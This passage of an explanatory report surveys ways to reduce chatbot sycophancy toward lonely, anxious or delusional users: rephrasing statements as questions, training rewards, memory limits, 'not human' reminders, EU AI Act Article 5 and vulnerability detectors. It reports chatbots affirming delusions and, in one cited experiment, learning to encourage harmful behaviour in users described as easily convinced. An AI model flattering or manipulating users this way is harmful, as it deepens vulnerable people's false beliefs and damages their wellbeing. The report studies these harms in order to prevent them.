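A safeguard can also change the message before the model answers it. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, started with 40 yes/no questions that had no clear answer. A language model turned each one into ten statements, some plain and others beginning with phrases such as "I believe" or "I am convinced". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to all of them, and two models scored the responses for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

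Questions produced almost no sycophancy, while statements making the same claim produced noticeably more. The more certain the user sounded, the more sycophantic the answer. The researchers then told the models to turn a statement into a question before answering, so that "I'm convinced the charge is unfair" would become "Is the charge unfair?" In another version, a separate model did the rephrasing and passed on only the question. The table converts their estimates into changes in the odds that an answer scores above any given level of sycophancy:

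| Safeguard | Reduction in odds |
|---|---|
| Tell the model not to be sycophantic | 46% |
| Tell it to rephrase the statement as a question first | 62% |
| Have a separate model rephrase it | 81% |

This is good evidence that rephrasing changes what models write, at least in reply to a single message. But most of the answers weren't very sycophantic to begin with (the median score was 1 out of 15). A model wrote all the messages, and no users read the answers.

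The method could be useful for delusions, because people usually state them with certainty, and certainty drew the most sycophancy. But rephrasing also removes information. If the nurse writes that she is convinced her colleagues are shutting her out, she is also telling the chatbot that she is upset. A model that received only the question "Are the colleagues excluding someone?" might answer it fairly and overlook her distress. Dubois and colleagues recommend exceptions for when people want reassurance. Another option would be to judge the claim from the question and the person's state of mind from the original message, but their study didn't test this.

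Users can apply the method themselves by asking questions instead of stating opinions. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who do this, and others who use custom instructions or memory to make a chatbot challenge them. But these people have already noticed the problem. Someone who takes a chatbot's agreement as proof of a plot has no reason to ask it to disagree. One user who had switched to Grok said it was "doing everything right", although Grok 4 had the worst average score in the clinical audit.

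### Training and published rules

Training can reduce sycophancy without any effort from the user, but it is hard to make a model resist pressure while still letting it change its answer for a good reason. The chatbot should keep to its correction if the nurse only repeats that night staff must pay the charge, but accept that she is right if she pastes in a new council notice that ends the exemption. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that training against agreement can damage a model's ability to change its answer when it has good reason to.

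Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, tried to separate the two by splitting the training reward into five parts. These reward a model for resisting pressure, sticking to the evidence it has been given, keeping a consistent position, avoiding needless agreement and getting facts right. The method reduced sycophancy in all five models tested, and by up to 17 points on a separate test in which the user hints at an answer.

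Developers have also made changes to reduce sycophancy. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites a training reward targeting sycophancy that OpenAI documented after withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o. Dubois and colleagues found GPT-5 much less sycophantic than GPT-4o. Such training may explain the difference, but the two models differ in many other ways. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec and the constitution Anthropic released for Claude in January 2026 both include rules against sycophancy. These rules describe how the companies want their models to behave, but tests are needed to show whether the models comply.

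Anthropic has published one such test, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. The figure was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. Lonely people may well ask about relationships, and some delusions have spiritual themes, so the 9% average could understate the risk to these users.

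Other suggestions remain untested. In the Associated Press report *AI is so sycophantic there's a Reddit channel called 'AITA'* (O'Brien, 2026), Myra Cheng, who led the experiments on quarrels, proposes that chatbots could begin some answers with "Wait a minute". Her colleague Cinoo Lee suggests that chatbots ask the user what the other person might be feeling. Their experiments give some support to Lee's suggestion, since the agreeable chatbot mentioned the other person less often.

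### Limiting memory

Without memory of a user, a chatbot has fewer of that user's views to agree with. Jain's team found that a memory profile made some models much more sycophantic, so removing it should make those models less so. But Kirk's team found memory had no detectable effect on people's well-being or on how much they liked a chatbot. Nobody appears to have tested limiting memory as protection for vulnerable users.

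Turning memory off still leaves the current conversation in the prompt. In the chat logs of people with delusions, a chatbot's own earlier delusional messages had the largest overall influence on what it wrote next. Starting a new conversation would remove those messages, but a memory feature might bring them back, so the two measures might work better together than separately. Researchers could test this safely with simulated users by starting a new conversation at random points, with memory on or off, and comparing how often the chatbot endorses the delusion afterwards.

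If the chatbot forgot what users told it, the nurse would have to explain her shifts again each time she asked about buses. Someone who has told a chatbot about an earlier psychotic episode might want it to remember, so that it responds carefully if the same fears return. A narrower limit on memory would keep such facts but leave the user's opinions and suspicions out of the prompt when the user asks whether they are true.

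### Reminders that it isn't human

Some policies require chatbots to remind people regularly that they are not talking to a human. An opinion piece in Undark (2025) argues for frequent reminders during emotionally sensitive conversations, instead of a single notice at the start. It also calls for chatbots to stop mirroring delusions and to direct people who show signs of crisis to human help.

In a February 2026 opinion paper, summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminding isolated people that a chatbot isn't a person could make them more distressed. Someone who turns to a chatbot because they have nobody else may find it painful to be told this repeatedly. Laestadius also doubts that reminders will do much for people who deliberately choose to talk to a chatbot,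 since they know what it is. According to the radio station WUWM, the two researchers add that a reminder might encourage people to reveal more intimate secrets, without the legal protection they would have with a doctor or lawyer.

These are reasonable predictions, but neither side has tested them in a trial. Michigan State University (2026) reports that the researchers call for studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to word them. The closest evidence is Kim's study, in which adolescents felt less close to a chatbot that said it had no feelings. This might mean they would depend on it less, or only that they found it less comforting.

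A reminder may also address the wrong belief. A paranoid user can know that a chatbot is a machine and trust it because a machine seems to have no motive to lie. Telling the nurse "I have only heard your side, and I can't check what your colleagues intended" would give her a better reason to doubt the answer than "I am not human". An experiment could test each message against no reminder and measure users' distress, time spent with the chatbot and confidence in their suspicions.

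### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

One of the bans in the EU's AI Act, Article 5(1)(b), prohibits companies from selling, supplying or using an AI system that exploits a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". It applies only if the exploitation is meant to materially distort the person's behaviour or has that effect, and the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The company doesn't have to intend the exploitation, the distortion or the harm.

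In its guidelines on the ban, the European Commission defines disability broadly, as long-term physical, mental, intellectual or sensory impairments that, together with other barriers, keep people from taking a full part in society. A specific social or economic situation means something like extreme poverty, refugee status or membership of an ethnic minority. Applied to the users most at risk, these definitions give the following results:

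| Adult user | Does Article 5(1)(b) protect them? |
|---|---|
| Lonely | No, because the Commission excludes loneliness as something anyone may experience |
| Prone to worry | No, unless it amounts to a disability |
| Long-term, disabling anxiety disorder | Probably, as a mental impairment |
| Suspicious of others, but not ill | No |
| Long-term psychotic illness | Probably, as a mental impairment |
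| First psychotic episode | Unclear, because it may not yet be long-term |

A lonely person who is also a child, a refugee or an older person with declining memory could qualify for protection on those grounds, but only if the system exploits that vulnerability.

Article 5(1)(a) may still protect people outside these groups, as it bans harmful techniques that are subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. The Commission gives the example of a companion app that makes people emotionally dependent and could lead to suicidal behaviour. A human-like, engaging app is allowed if it doesn't cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. Authorities normally consider how a technique would affect an average member of the group, but they can consider its effect on a particular person when the manipulation is highly tailored.

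It is less clear whether either ban covers ordinary sycophancy. Suppose a chatbot keeps agreeing with a man who has schizophrenia that his neighbours are poisoning him, and he stops eating. The harm is significant, and he probably counts as disabled. But the chatbot agrees with everyone, and the Commission says Article 5(1)(a) should take precedence when exploitation doesn't depend on a particular vulnerability. A court would then have to decide whether a habit of agreeing is manipulative or deceptive. The Commission's view on intent would help the man's case but not settle it. The Commission thinks a well-being chatbot that pushes people into dangerous habits can break the ban if its provider failed to take suitable precautions, even if the provider meant no harm.

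Most of the persuasion researchers have measured would be legal either way. Moving the nurse's view of the charge by 8 points does her no significant harm. The Commission also distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, in which the aims are open and people can decide freely.

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025 (Bundesnetzagentur, *Prohibited practices*). The guidelines, which followed two days later, aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say. An amendment in force since July 2026 added two bans, effective 2 December, on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Neither concerns loneliness or mental illness. The maximum fine for breaking them is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation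 Milestones 2026* reported no known enforcement of any Article 5 ban as of April 2026, so the law's effect on chatbots remains untested.

### Deciding whom to protect

Dohnány and colleagues point out that existing filters catch openly dangerous messages, such as talk of suicide, but tend to miss beliefs that strengthen slowly. They propose that chatbots become more cautious when they detect signs of vulnerability. They also suggest a central service where users, teachers and therapists could report harm, like the UK's scheme for reporting the side effects of medicines. Neither proposal has been tested in a study.

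Detecting vulnerability is hard because the most serious conditions are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users, or about 700 in a million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that recognised 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 630 people correctly and 9,993 wrongly. Only about 6% of those flagged would show such signs. If a flag leads to a gentler check on the next answer, the mistakes may not matter much. If it turns off the chatbot's memory or sends the user to a crisis line, thousands of people would lose something useful or feel insulted for no reason.

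A detector also creates the information someone would need to exploit vulnerable people. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, chatbots learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the users whose background notes described them as easily convinced. A note that the nurse is lonely could lead one chatbot to suggest she call a friend and another to keep her talking.

Measures that apply to everyone, such as rephrasing statements as questions or training models to disagree when the facts require it, avoid these problems because they don't depend on knowing who is ill. They could make answers feel colder for everyone and, as in Naveed and Fain's experiment, less satisfying. But the nurse can keep a chatbot that remembers her shifts and finds her a bus, since it needs to ignore her profile only when judging whether she is right.
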